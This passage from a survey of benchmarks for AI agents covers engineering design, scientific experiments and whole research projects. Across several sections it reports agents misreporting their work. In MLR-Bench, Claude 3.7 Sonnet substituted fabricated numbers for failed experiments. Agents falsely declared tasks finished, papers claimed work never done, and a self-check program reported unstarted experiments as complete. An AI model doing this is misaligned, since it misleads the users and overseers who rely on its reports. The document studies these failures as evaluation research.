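| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
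| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 21.1 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 17.7 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 |

Which model does best depends on the time limit. Astra is well ahead of Fable 5.2 on short runs and well behind on long ones. The two GPT models work almost until time runs out at every limit. Fable 5.2 stops after 82 to 88% of its time and Opus 5.5 after 60 to 75%, even when the limit is 128 times longer. The Claude models seem to fit their work to the time limit rather than to what the task needs.

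A longer deadline can therefore improve an agent's work even if the agent never uses the extra time. With a stated limit of eight hours instead of four, Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task and 7.1 points higher on a storm-surge forecasting task. Yet under the eight-hour limit, it finished within four hours in 38 of 48 aircraft runs and 40 of 48 storm-surge runs. On the aircraft task, the shorter deadline made it rush its practice flights. It typically made the last one after 51 minutes, compared with 79 minutes under the longer deadline. Raising the limit to sixteen hours added another 10.8 points.

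The effect does not hold for every model. GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours on the aircraft and got the same score whether its time limit was eight hours or sixteen.

Agents can usually recognise the better of two attempts, but splitting the available time between two attempts lowered their scores in a test by Cole and colleagues. On five tasks with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, they compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, from which they submitted the one with the better visible score. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher. Halving the time lowered the score by 9.7 points, and having two attempts to choose from recovered only 4.0 of those points. Even if the better short run had always been chosen, the full-length run would have scored 3.4 points higher.

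Continuous runs beat fresh starts by 13 points on training a language model, but by practically nothing on the satellite images or on arranging functions in memory. They did better on average, as they did in EdgeBench. Opus 5.5 never ran out of time in its 720 runs, so its losses came from how it paced itself, not from interrupted work.

### Whether agents lacked the right method

Agents might fail on these tasks because they lack knowledge of the relevant methods. To test this, Cole and colleagues ran five models on every task with and without web search. Search changed the average raw result by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. But few agents had used it, so on five of the tasks the team told Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to research earlier work before writing any code. The two models searched in 79 of 80 runs, and their results were the same as those of agents without web access.

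Of the 180 ideas from the web that reached the finished work, 132 also appeared in the same model's runs without search, so the model could usually have reached them without help. The most useful searches were for small facts, such as the exact form of a processor instruction.

This is good evidence that agents on OWE-Bench were limited by execution, as Zhu and colleagues argued in their position paper, although execution here means adapting a known method to a new problem. The result partly reflects the choice of tasks. Cole and colleagues accepted a task only if a lot of engineering remained after someone had adapted the public work, so finding a good method could not have been enough.

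### Designs that pass through several programs

Most OWE-Bench tasks produce one program or design, whereas industrial projects often move between software for drawing, simulation and manufacturing. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,301 tasks in 26 professional applications, including AutoCAD for technical drawing, Abaqus for simulating stresses and KiCad for circuit boards. The agent types commands and runs scripts in about half the tasks, and works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard in the rest.

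After the agent finishes, a program opens the agent's files and checks properties such as dimensions, loads and electrical connections. Most tasks count as solved only if every check passes. In tasks that require improving a design, a valid design can earn partial credit.

Gao and colleagues tested seven models on 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. To separate the difficulty of a type of task from the difficulty of the software, they also compared each type with simpler tasks in the same programs:

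| What the agent has to do | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Share of the simpler tasks' score, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a task in one named program | 50.3 | 44.6 | Basis for comparison |
| Build a model from a drawing | 66.7 | 50.0 | 68% |
| Improve a design | 32.8 | 36.4 | 64% |
| Choose a suitable program and use it | 25.0 | 17.9 | 30% |
| Take a design through several programs | 8.3 | 4.2 | 11% |
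| Produce a design with any software | 50.0 | 40.0 | Not compared |

Agents did worst when they had to take a design through several programs, succeeding in only 6 of 168 runs. Some errors occurred as the work passed from one program to another. In one run, a drawing of a part with cooling fins lost its correct scale when the agent imported it into SolidWorks. The agent fixed the units, but the error came back after a crash and a second import. The agent then kept trying to prepare the distorted part for simulation until it reached the 300-turn limit.

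The low success rate also reflects how much the instructions require. Gao and colleagues gave the seven models two versions of four design problems. One version prescribed four programs and their order, and all 28 runs failed. The other allowed any software and required only the finished 3D model, and 13 of 28 runs succeeded. Gao and colleagues conclude that transferring work between programs is the main obstacle.

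But the prescribed version also required 18 files, including reports and a log of the software used. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each file right would get all 18 right only about 15% of the time. In one run, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed because its log was 478 bytes and the minimum was 500. In another task, an agent pulled on a part with the right total force but entered it as a pressure, which the instructions did not allow. Breaking such requirements is different from being unable to produce the design, though an employer may well care about them. The 3.6% success rate therefore makes agents look worse at engineering across several programs than they are.

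Operating the software was a separate difficulty, and every model scored lower with a mouse and keyboard than with commands. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 with commands, almost the same as Opus 5, but only 2.0 with a mouse and keyboard. More than half of the mouse-and-keyboard failures came from reaching the turn limit, because each operation takes many more steps that way.

In tasks that required improving a design, most runs failed before the design's quality could affect the score. Of 231 runs, 169 scored zero, usually because the design broke a basic requirement. Some of the partial scores are also misleading, because the starting design does not always score zero in these tasks, whereas it does in OWE-Bench. In one task on modelling a surface, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.804, but the surface it started with would have scored 0.880.

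The strongest models usually failed by declaring that they had finished when they had not. This accounted for 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74% of Opus 5's. In one of Sol's runs, a screw hole in a thermal camera mount still contained 3.7 cubic millimetres of material, when the task allowed only 0.1.

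## Designing and running scientific experiments

An engineering brief states what the finished design has to achieve, but an agent doing an experiment also has to decide what to measure, which explanations to rule out and whether the result answers the question. The best agents of late 2026 complete about two thirds of the difficult workflows that scientists have specified, but they do much worse when they have to design the experiments themselves.

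### Grading one step or the whole experiment

To test whether a new training technique makes image classifiers more accurate, for example, an agent first designs the experiment by choosing the data, the existing technique to compare against and what to hold constant. It then writes the code (implementation), runs it, analyses the output and draws a conclusion.

A benchmark can test any one of these steps by supplying finished versions of the earlier ones. This shows whether an agent can do the step, but not whether it can build on its own earlier work. Alternatively, the agent can do all the steps, and graders score each one and count the experiments in which every step was right.

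*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) grades agents on complete experiments. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR in 2024. For each task, the agent receives a research question, a rough description of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has 40 minutes and four graphics processors.

A language model, o3-mini, first searches the agent's log for forbidden shortcuts, such as opening the original paper or using invented data. It then compares the agent's design, code and conclusion with the original paper's, and a separate program checks whether the code runs on a clean machine. Analysis is scored only as part of the conclusion.

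| Model, in OpenHands | Design | Code | Code runs | Conclusion | Design, code and conclusion all correct | All correct, and code runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 13.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6% | 26.2% | 9.3% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best of these models, o3-mini, got about two experiments entirely right. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

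o3-mini got most of the individual steps wrong, so the 0.5% cannot be explained only by a failure to join steps together. If the four scores were independent chances of success, it would have got everything right only about 0.1% of the time. The design and code scores also include partial credit, so its chance of getting either completely right was lower than its score in the table.

Kon and colleagues also applied the requirements one after another. On average across agents, only 20.6% of runs passed the first check, which was for forbidden shortcuts. Of all runs, 3.7% also had a correct design and conclusion, 0.4% also had correct code, and 0.2% met all these requirements with code that ran.

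To find out what went wrong, they sorted 3,238 observations about errors into types. The most common were:

| Step | Fault | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Variables missing or misclassified | 16.1% |
| Implementation | Essential component missing | 39.7% |
| Running | Environment or dependencies set up wrongly | 29.4% |
| Running | Errors in scripts or files | 23.8% |
| Conclusion | Content missing | 26.2% |
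| Conclusion | Results misinterpreted | 19.7% |

The percentages show that setting up software was a serious obstacle, as it was in GitTaskBench. They add up to more than 100, so they cannot be shares of a single total and do not show which step failed most often. In one example of misinterpretation, an agent credited a technique with improving a compressed model without comparing the model with and without the technique.

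Some of the design errors may be valid choices, because the graders use the published experiment as the answer and penalise additions to it. A researcher could often answer the same question with a different experiment, but an agent that did so would lose marks. Agents could also gain undeserved marks. In OpenHands, they often described a plausible experiment without running it and still earned partial credit for design and code.

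### Invented results

A failed run does much more harm if the agent hides it. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research topics from machine-learning workshops and divided the work into generating an idea, writing a proposal, running experiments and writing a paper. Two language models graded each stage out of ten. Ideas and proposals scored about 8 overall, but papers from agents that did all four stages averaged between 3.8 and 4.7.

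The experiments were the main problem. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out ten of them, and in eight it reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment it had described. According to the logs, this often began with an ordinary failure, such as a crash or a missing software library. The agent then generated plausible numbers in place of real results, even when explicitly told not to.

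The 80% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten tasks. The agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. But the evidence for each case is good, since the logs record what the agent ran.

A reader who sees only the finished paper may not notice that the agent failed to run the experiment. Human reviewers caught some cases because the numbers made no sense. One paper, for example, reported 0.65 for random sampling, where the reviewer expected about 0.5. The model judges caught more because they could also read the code. Grading only the write-up can therefore make an experiment look successful when the agent failed to run it.

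Chen and colleagues found the same problem in AI Scientist-v2, a system that produces whole papers. More than half of each system's ten papers contained invented results, and more than half described methods that the code did not implement. Nearly all of AI Scientist-v2's papers had both faults. Human annotators confirmed these cases, but they reviewed evidence that the model judges had gathered, so they could have missed faults that the judges overlooked.

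The overall ratings are less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave AI Scientist-v2 an average of 5.0 and the *MLR-Bench* agent 2.2, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them 3.5 and 5.7. Averaged across both judges, the two systems score similarly, at 4.25 and 3.95, even though the judges ranked them in opposite order. Claude's ratings may have been biased towards its own work, since the same Claude model had run the experiments for the *MLR-Bench* agent.

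Work from 2026 still finds misreporting of this kind. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests agents on open scientific problems. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in AI-written papers, reports that *Into the Unknown* recorded 114 integrity failures, most of them claims of work the agent never did or numbers that contradicted its own records. It also cites research in which agents defended explanations that their own data contradicted. These findings don't show whether such misreporting has become less common since *MLR-Bench*.

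### Workflows from researchers' own work

Terminal-Bench-Science tests agents on work that practising scientists have done themselves. The Terminal-Bench team accepted only 70 of 920 proposals, partly because it rejected any task that frontier systems already solved easily. The agent works at a command line and produces something that a program can check, such as an analysis, a simulation or a proof. The check runs in a separate environment, as in the later versions of Terminal-Bench.

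In one task, the agent classifies 40 lakes on the surface of the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using a season of satellite images and a written protocol from experts. In another, the agent estimates the strength of early gravitational waves from the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. It then receives spectra that the usual model does not describe properly, and it has to find the fault and extend the model to remove the bias from its estimate. The lake task mostly requires following instructions carefully, while the second task also requires diagnosis and some design.

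When version 0.1 came out in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 30.0%. By October, it had fallen to fourth on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*:

| Model (and scaffold) | Model released | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | September 2026 | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude Code) | September 2026 | 63.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | September 2026 | 40.0% |
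| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | July 2026 | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | July 2026 | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | May 2026 | 10.5% |

The best score rose from 10.5% to 68.1% between models released just over three months apart, an even faster rise than on the Remote Labor Index.

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is uncertain. It amounts to ten successes out of 210 attempts, with each model attempting every task three times. Snorkel AI gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, calculated as if all 210 attempts were independent. But repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger.

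Scores also depend on how a laboratory runs the test. According to launch figures that the software company Vellum republished, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% instead of 40.0% in Anthropic's own run. OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, slightly below the leaderboard's figure.

These scores mainly measure how well agents carry out research that someone else planned. The Terminal-Bench team wants agents to take over demanding and time-consuming workflows, leaving scientists to define questions, form hypotheses and interpret results. An agent that resolves two thirds of these tasks could be a very useful research assistant, but might not know which experiment to run next.

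### Completing most steps and completing all of them

AstaBench, from the research institute Ai2, covers more than 2,400 problems in four categories: scientific literature, coding, data analysis and end-to-end discovery. In the hardest end-to-end tasks, the agent must turn a research idea into working code and a written report. In August 2025, the best agent often completed 60 to 70% of the required steps but finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly, according to Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026).

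Both numbers can describe the same work. If a task has eight steps and an agent has an independent 65% chance of completing each, it will complete 65% of the steps on average but all eight only about 3% of the time. The same compounding makes long software projects hard. Here, unlike in *EXP-Bench*, the agent could do most of the individual steps.

Which count matters, completed steps or perfect tasks, depends on what the agent left out. A researcher can easily add a missing chart to an otherwise sound report, but if the agent left out the comparison that the conclusion depends on, the other seven steps are of little use. The step count treats these omissions alike unless graders weight the steps, and the perfect-task count treats both as total failures.

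In April 2026, Ai2 published results for newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, at 58.0%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 55.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.9%, about the same as Ai2's own Asta v0, which had led in August 2025. GPT-5.5 led the other current models in coding, data analysis and literature, but was weaker on end-to-end tasks.

Opus 4.7 led the end-to-end category, scoring 10.2 points (17%) more than Opus 4.6, which implies scores of about 70 and 60 out of 100. It also took 54% more steps and cost 65% more to run. A Claude model judged this category, which may have helped both Claude models.

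The update does not give the share of end-to-end tasks that Opus 4.7 completed perfectly. If the category score still comes mostly from completed steps, that share could be small. In the eight-step example, raising the share of steps completed from 60% to 70% raises the share of perfect tasks only from about 2% to 6%, while going from 85% to 95% raises it from 27% to 66%. Agents can therefore improve steadily at individual steps for a long time before they suddenly start finishing whole experiments. This may partly explain why scores on Terminal-Bench-Science rose so quickly.

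### Experiments in a simulated laboratory

Experiments in chemistry or biology are harder to grade than experiments on a computer, because someone has to carry them out. Wan and Zhu (2026) therefore built simulated versions of real laboratories for *TwinLab-Bench*. They distinguish between carrying out a given workflow, choosing the next measurement from a fixed set, and designing an experiment from scratch. Their tasks target the third ability, because existing benchmarks mainly test the first two. The score depends mainly on whether the agent's final report reaches the right conclusions and supports them with evidence from its own experiments. They don't grade the designs themselves or score the first two abilities separately.

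Each of their 52 tasks starts from the records of real research, which they divide at a particular moment. A run then goes as follows:

1. The tested agent receives the notebooks, raw data and provisional conclusions that the laboratory had at that moment.
2. It describes an experiment in ordinary language, including the materials, settings and number of repeats.
3. A second agent, the TwinLab agent, looks for the result in the laboratory's full records. If the laboratory never did that experiment, the TwinLab agent runs a program fitted to the laboratory's data to calculate a likely reading.
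4. Each experiment uses up part of a budget, such as laboratory days, and may use up scarce materials for good.
5. The tested agent writes a report, and a third agent compares it with what the laboratory later found.

In most tasks, the agent must decide which of a laboratory's provisional conclusions are true. In one, a test for glycogen, a stored sugar, gives readings about 30% too low in oyster tissue because a step meant to transfer one microlitre of sample delivers only about 70% of that. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested that transfer and attributed the low readings to the calibration.

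| Model | All tasks | Physical sciences | Life sciences | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.0 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.2 | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.7 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.7 | 32.0 | 33.2 | 24.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 18.2 | 14.9 | 23.4 |

Scores are out of 100, but a report gets zero if it misses any of the task's core findings. Fable 5.2 must therefore have got all the core findings right in at least 24 of the 52 tasks. Eleven tasks ask only for an analysis of existing data, so the average does not measure experimental design alone.

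GPT-6 Astra resolved 68.1% of attempts on Terminal-Bench-Science but averaged 30.7 here. The two benchmarks count success differently and both use tasks selected to be hard, so the size of the drop means little, though the drop is consistent with design being harder for agents than carrying out a specified workflow. The ranking of the models is also uncertain because most of them attempted each task only once. DeepSeek-flash's scores ranged from 15.9 to 21.9 over three runs of the full set.

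Wan and Zhu report that an expert's solution scores 97.8, but they took it from records that already contained the answer, so it is not a fair human baseline. A scientist given the same notebooks and budget would presumably score lower. Without that comparison, it is unclear how poor a score of 45 is.

### How far the simulation can replace a laboratory

A much simpler simulation could ask a language model to make up the readings. Wan and Zhu tested this by repeating requests that real laboratories had made. With only the task description, the model's answers disagreed with the laboratories' records 41% of the time. Giving it the raw files reduced this to 14%, and the full TwinLab agent disagreed 2% of the time. The test covered experiments the laboratories had already done, so the correct results were on record.

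Predicting new experiments is a harder test of the calculating programs. For three tasks, Wan and Zhu hid some recorded measurements and rebuilt the programs without them. The median error was 0.74% when the hidden conditions lay between those of the remaining measurements and 2.47% when they lay outside that range. Those errors are small, but across this and a follow-up test, only 19 of 29 predictions fell within twice the normal variation between repeated measurements. Nearly all should have done so if the programs were as accurate as repeating the experiment.

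About 76% of the readings agents received came from the records or from programs fitted to the same laboratory's data. The rest depended on assumptions. When Wan and Zhu replaced these with other plausible assumptions in six tasks, the verdict changed in two of 12 comparable runs. In a radiocarbon dating task, however, the correct conclusion itself depends on one of these assumptions.

The agents also seem to have relied on their experiments rather than memory. When questioned without tools, Opus 5.5 could not recall the published conclusion for any of the tasks. With no budget for experiments, it passed none of the 33 tasks whose decisive evidence was missing from the starting files. In another test, Wan and Zhu secretly changed the true cause of a problem without changing the starting files. The agent's conclusion matched the new cause in eight of the ten cases that allowed a verdict.

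This is good evidence that *TwinLab-Bench* tests experimental reasoning close to what a laboratory has already done. It does not test practical skill, because the tested agent never handles equipment. The agent only describes what to do, and the TwinLab agent does it. The benchmark is also a poor test of discovery, because the simulation can only return readings based on what was already known, even if an agent proposes an experiment that would have surprised the original scientists.

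### Why self-designed experiments fail

Wan and Zhu examined 16 runs in which Opus 5.5 scored zero on tasks that needed experiments. In seven, the agent accepted an explanation without running an experiment that could distinguish it from the alternatives, as in the oyster task. In four, it chose a procedure based on weak early evidence, and in one it used up a scarce material too soon. In the other four, it made mistakes when interpreting its results or writing the report. None of the 16 failed because the agent could not carry out an experiment, although the laboratory was simulated, which removes most of the ways that could happen.

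A better plan would have prevented only some of these failures. Opus 5.5 wrote a plan before each run. It earned 87% of the marks for required decisions that the plan fully stated and 62% for those the plan did not mention, so it must have worked out many of the missing decisions during the run. A benchmark that graded only the written plan would often misjudge the experiment.

Opus 5.5 lost marks on 11 decisions that it had fully planned. In nine of them, it ran the planned experiment but misread or misreported the results. In one case, it regrew a cell line twice to check whether the line grew normally. Both cultures grew poorly, but it still called the line normal.

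More experiments would not have helped much. Across the tasks where experiments draw on a budget, only eight of Opus 5.5's 21 failed runs had used at least 90% of it. Wan and Zhu repeated those eight with twice the budget, and two passed. Three of the six that failed again left more than 30% of the larger budget unused.

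## Complete research projects judged by experts

The graders of *TwinLab-Bench* can check an agent's conclusions because each task comes from a laboratory that later found the answer, but an open research question has no known answer to check against. If the agent is instead scored on how much it improves a number, someone has already decided what would count as an answer, which is a large part of the research. The agent would also get no credit for showing convincingly that a promising method doesn't work. People therefore have to judge the finished project, and their verdict is more reliable if they know the question well.

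### Why acceptance by peer review is weak evidence

Two AI systems became well known in 2025 because human reviewers accepted their papers. One was Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, whose developers submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), one paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 and ranked in the top 45% of submissions, while the other two fell short of acceptance. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed beforehand.

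The workshop was fairly easy to get into. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that it accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* notes that the developers had also picked the three ideas from 40 that the system generated. The papers were therefore not typical of its output.

The main ACL conference accepted a paper by Zochi, an AI system from the company Intology, on getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. People helped prepare the manuscript and respond to the reviewers. The acceptance is better evidence than a workshop paper because the main conference has a higher standard, but it is still only one paper.

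Peer review was unreliable long before AI systems began submitting papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues summarise two experiments at NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. Since a committee accepts only about a quarter of submissions, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first one accepted. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments, but not to verify every line, so a reviewer could easily miss the kind of invented result that *MLR-Bench* found by reading agents' logs.

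Noisy reviews are a bigger problem when papers are cheap to produce. If each paper has a probability $p$ of acceptance and a developer submits $n$ of them, the chance of at least one acceptance is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each paper a system produces has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. The developer could then announce the success without mentioning the rejections. Sakana's developers disclosed their two failures, but blind review does not require disclosure.

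Some developers now use AI reviewers instead of experts, which is weaker evidence still. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1% of its system's papers met the acceptance standard of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The same tool recommended accepting early drafts of two papers that experts later rejected outright in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Verdicts also vary between AI reviewers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon rated all five of an agent's papers good enough for a workshop, while another model, Muse Wonder, gave a clear yes in only three of its ten reviews. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites experiments in which fabricated papers scored high enough for acceptance, and others in which rewording a paper without changing its content changed its score.

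### Asking the authors of an unpublished paper

Kirgis and colleagues developed a different test, called a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

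They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper examined whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other paper concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such models become less accurate, without any warning, when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change in harmless ways, and to explain why its method suited this type of model in particular.

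Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The model had six days, $3,000 of model credits, graphics processors and full access to the web. It could start subagents (copies of itself with their own instructions) and send drafts to several AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

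The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of processor time. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found and fixed the fault. Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 of their co-authors beforehand whether an agent would get stuck in errors it could not resolve. Of the 11 who answered, nine expected that it would.

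The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The projects did produce a few useful findings. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The Personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect, a result its reviewer considered significant. The co-authors' median estimate had been a 30% chance that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance. When asked why an agent might fail, seven of the 12 named creativity and judgement, and only one named execution.

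### Where the two projects went wrong

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the logs and identified five recurring failures.

The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The Personas agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model could score well by picking up vocabulary without changing in any deeper way.

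They also responded to criticism without much imagination. Both agents had a subagent review their drafts, and over 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its objections overlapped heavily with those the experts later raised. For example, both the subagent and the human reviewer complained that the Personas agent had "hand-picked" its traits. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were accurate but uninteresting. The reviews listed serious and trivial faults together, and the agents gave them similar weight.

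Neither agent started over when its approach was failing. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, but it spent them developing a paper about why the approaches failed. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and did not allow an agent to report that it had nothing worth publishing.

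Both agents managed their time and money badly. They left more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and had been told to use it. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Opus 5.5 also stopped early on OWE-Bench, where it could argue that it had no way to test further changes, but these agents still had a list of faults to work on.

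Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Each had one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest of the AI reviewing tools, but only one agent used it. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The last two problems look much easier to fix than the others. A scaffold could count pages and keep the agent working while money remains. It is less clear what would make an agent abandon a week's plan for a better one, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents got stuck on their early conclusions. The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to study failed pilot runs and improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, much the same mistake the agents had made in their research.

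### The same question with another model

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to find out whether OpenClaw was the problem. Whenever the agent stopped early, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper and then restarted the work.

This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It left nearly 100 hours unused. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. It improved on the first agent by finding a dataset with a real shift in the data, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

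The repeat makes it unlikely that a fault in OpenClaw explains the results. The fault was a plausible cause because it forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times, losing some of its working memory each time. But the Personas agent restarted only five times, and its paper was not noticeably better.

### How much two rejections can show

The two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents succeed, because an agent that could answer half of such questions well would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The logs are more informative, since the same failures appeared in pilot runs and in the repeat with a different model.

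The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with, which probably influenced them somewhat. In a side comment on the Personas paper, David Africa wrote that it "basically misses the point of our paper". A reviewer without a paper on the subject would not have made that complaint. Other objections depend much less on the reviewer's preferences. The TabPFN agent wrote its own version of a rival method although the original code was public, so its comparison may have been unfair. The alarm it recommended scored 0.76 on artificial data and only 0.60 on real data (guessing scores 0.5). The agents' own AI reviewers also rejected both papers, but they never saw a good paper, so they might have rejected anything.

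The study also had no human comparison group. The original authors worked on their papers for months, and another expert given the same question and six days might well have produced something a conference would reject. The study shows that the agents did not reach the standard of a leading conference, but not that they do worse than people given the same time.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI systems improving themselves will soon lead to runaway progress. This view could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. To guard against this, the team included people who disagreed with them, and it published the reviews and the logs of the Personas project. It held back the TabPFN logs because the original TabPFN paper was not yet public. They plan to repeat the evaluations regularly with newer models and more papers.

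### More questions and newer agents

*Into the Unknown*, published in October 2026, covers more questions and newer models, but uses a written standard instead of a human reviewer. Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its results become useless. The scientists specified in advance what a successful paper had to establish, and the agents could see these conditions. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every question, with no time limit, and GPT-6 Astra checked the papers, code and logs against the conditions.

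None of the 135 papers passed everything. The table shows how close five of the agents came:

| Agent | Papers that passed every honesty check (of 15) | Scientists' requirements met | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 83.6% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80.0% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 74.9% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71.0% | 2 |
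| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60.2% | 0 |

The headline figure of zero reflects a strict standard, since a single unmet requirement fails a paper. In 128 papers, required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. Only 83 missed the scientific targets, so about two in five reached them.

The main shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8, and the newer models did much better, so those evaluations probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. Astra's lead deserves some caution because Astra graded all the papers, including its own.

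Some of the same weaknesses appear in the logs. Lee, Kim and colleagues read 64 of them and found that 34 agents had noticed an unmet requirement and written it up as a limitation instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, found that its method missed the target and did worse than the existing one on all three new materials. It had already tried hard to improve the method, but then wrote the paper around these results instead of trying something else.

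Checking work too leniently was even more common, appearing in 58 of the 64 logs. For example, Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing experiments against the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

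The two studies seem to conflict on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had misrepresented results to make a paper look better. Yet in *Into the Unknown*, nine of Opus 4.8's 15 papers claimed work that the model had not done. The scaffold may explain part of the difference. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents, and it caught five cases in which they had invented or misreported results. The difference may also be partly due to chance. If 60% of Opus 4.8's papers contained false claims, two papers would both be free of them about one time in six.

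### Similar tests in the natural sciences

At about the same time as the shadow evaluations, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had experts compare AI-written papers in the natural sciences with published originals. Kirgis and colleagues note that the experts had not written the originals, which were already public. The experts were therefore less partial, but an agent could have found the answer in the published paper.

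*Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes what is probably the same study. None of the five AI systems matched the scope or depth of the originals, and results from the same system varied between runs.

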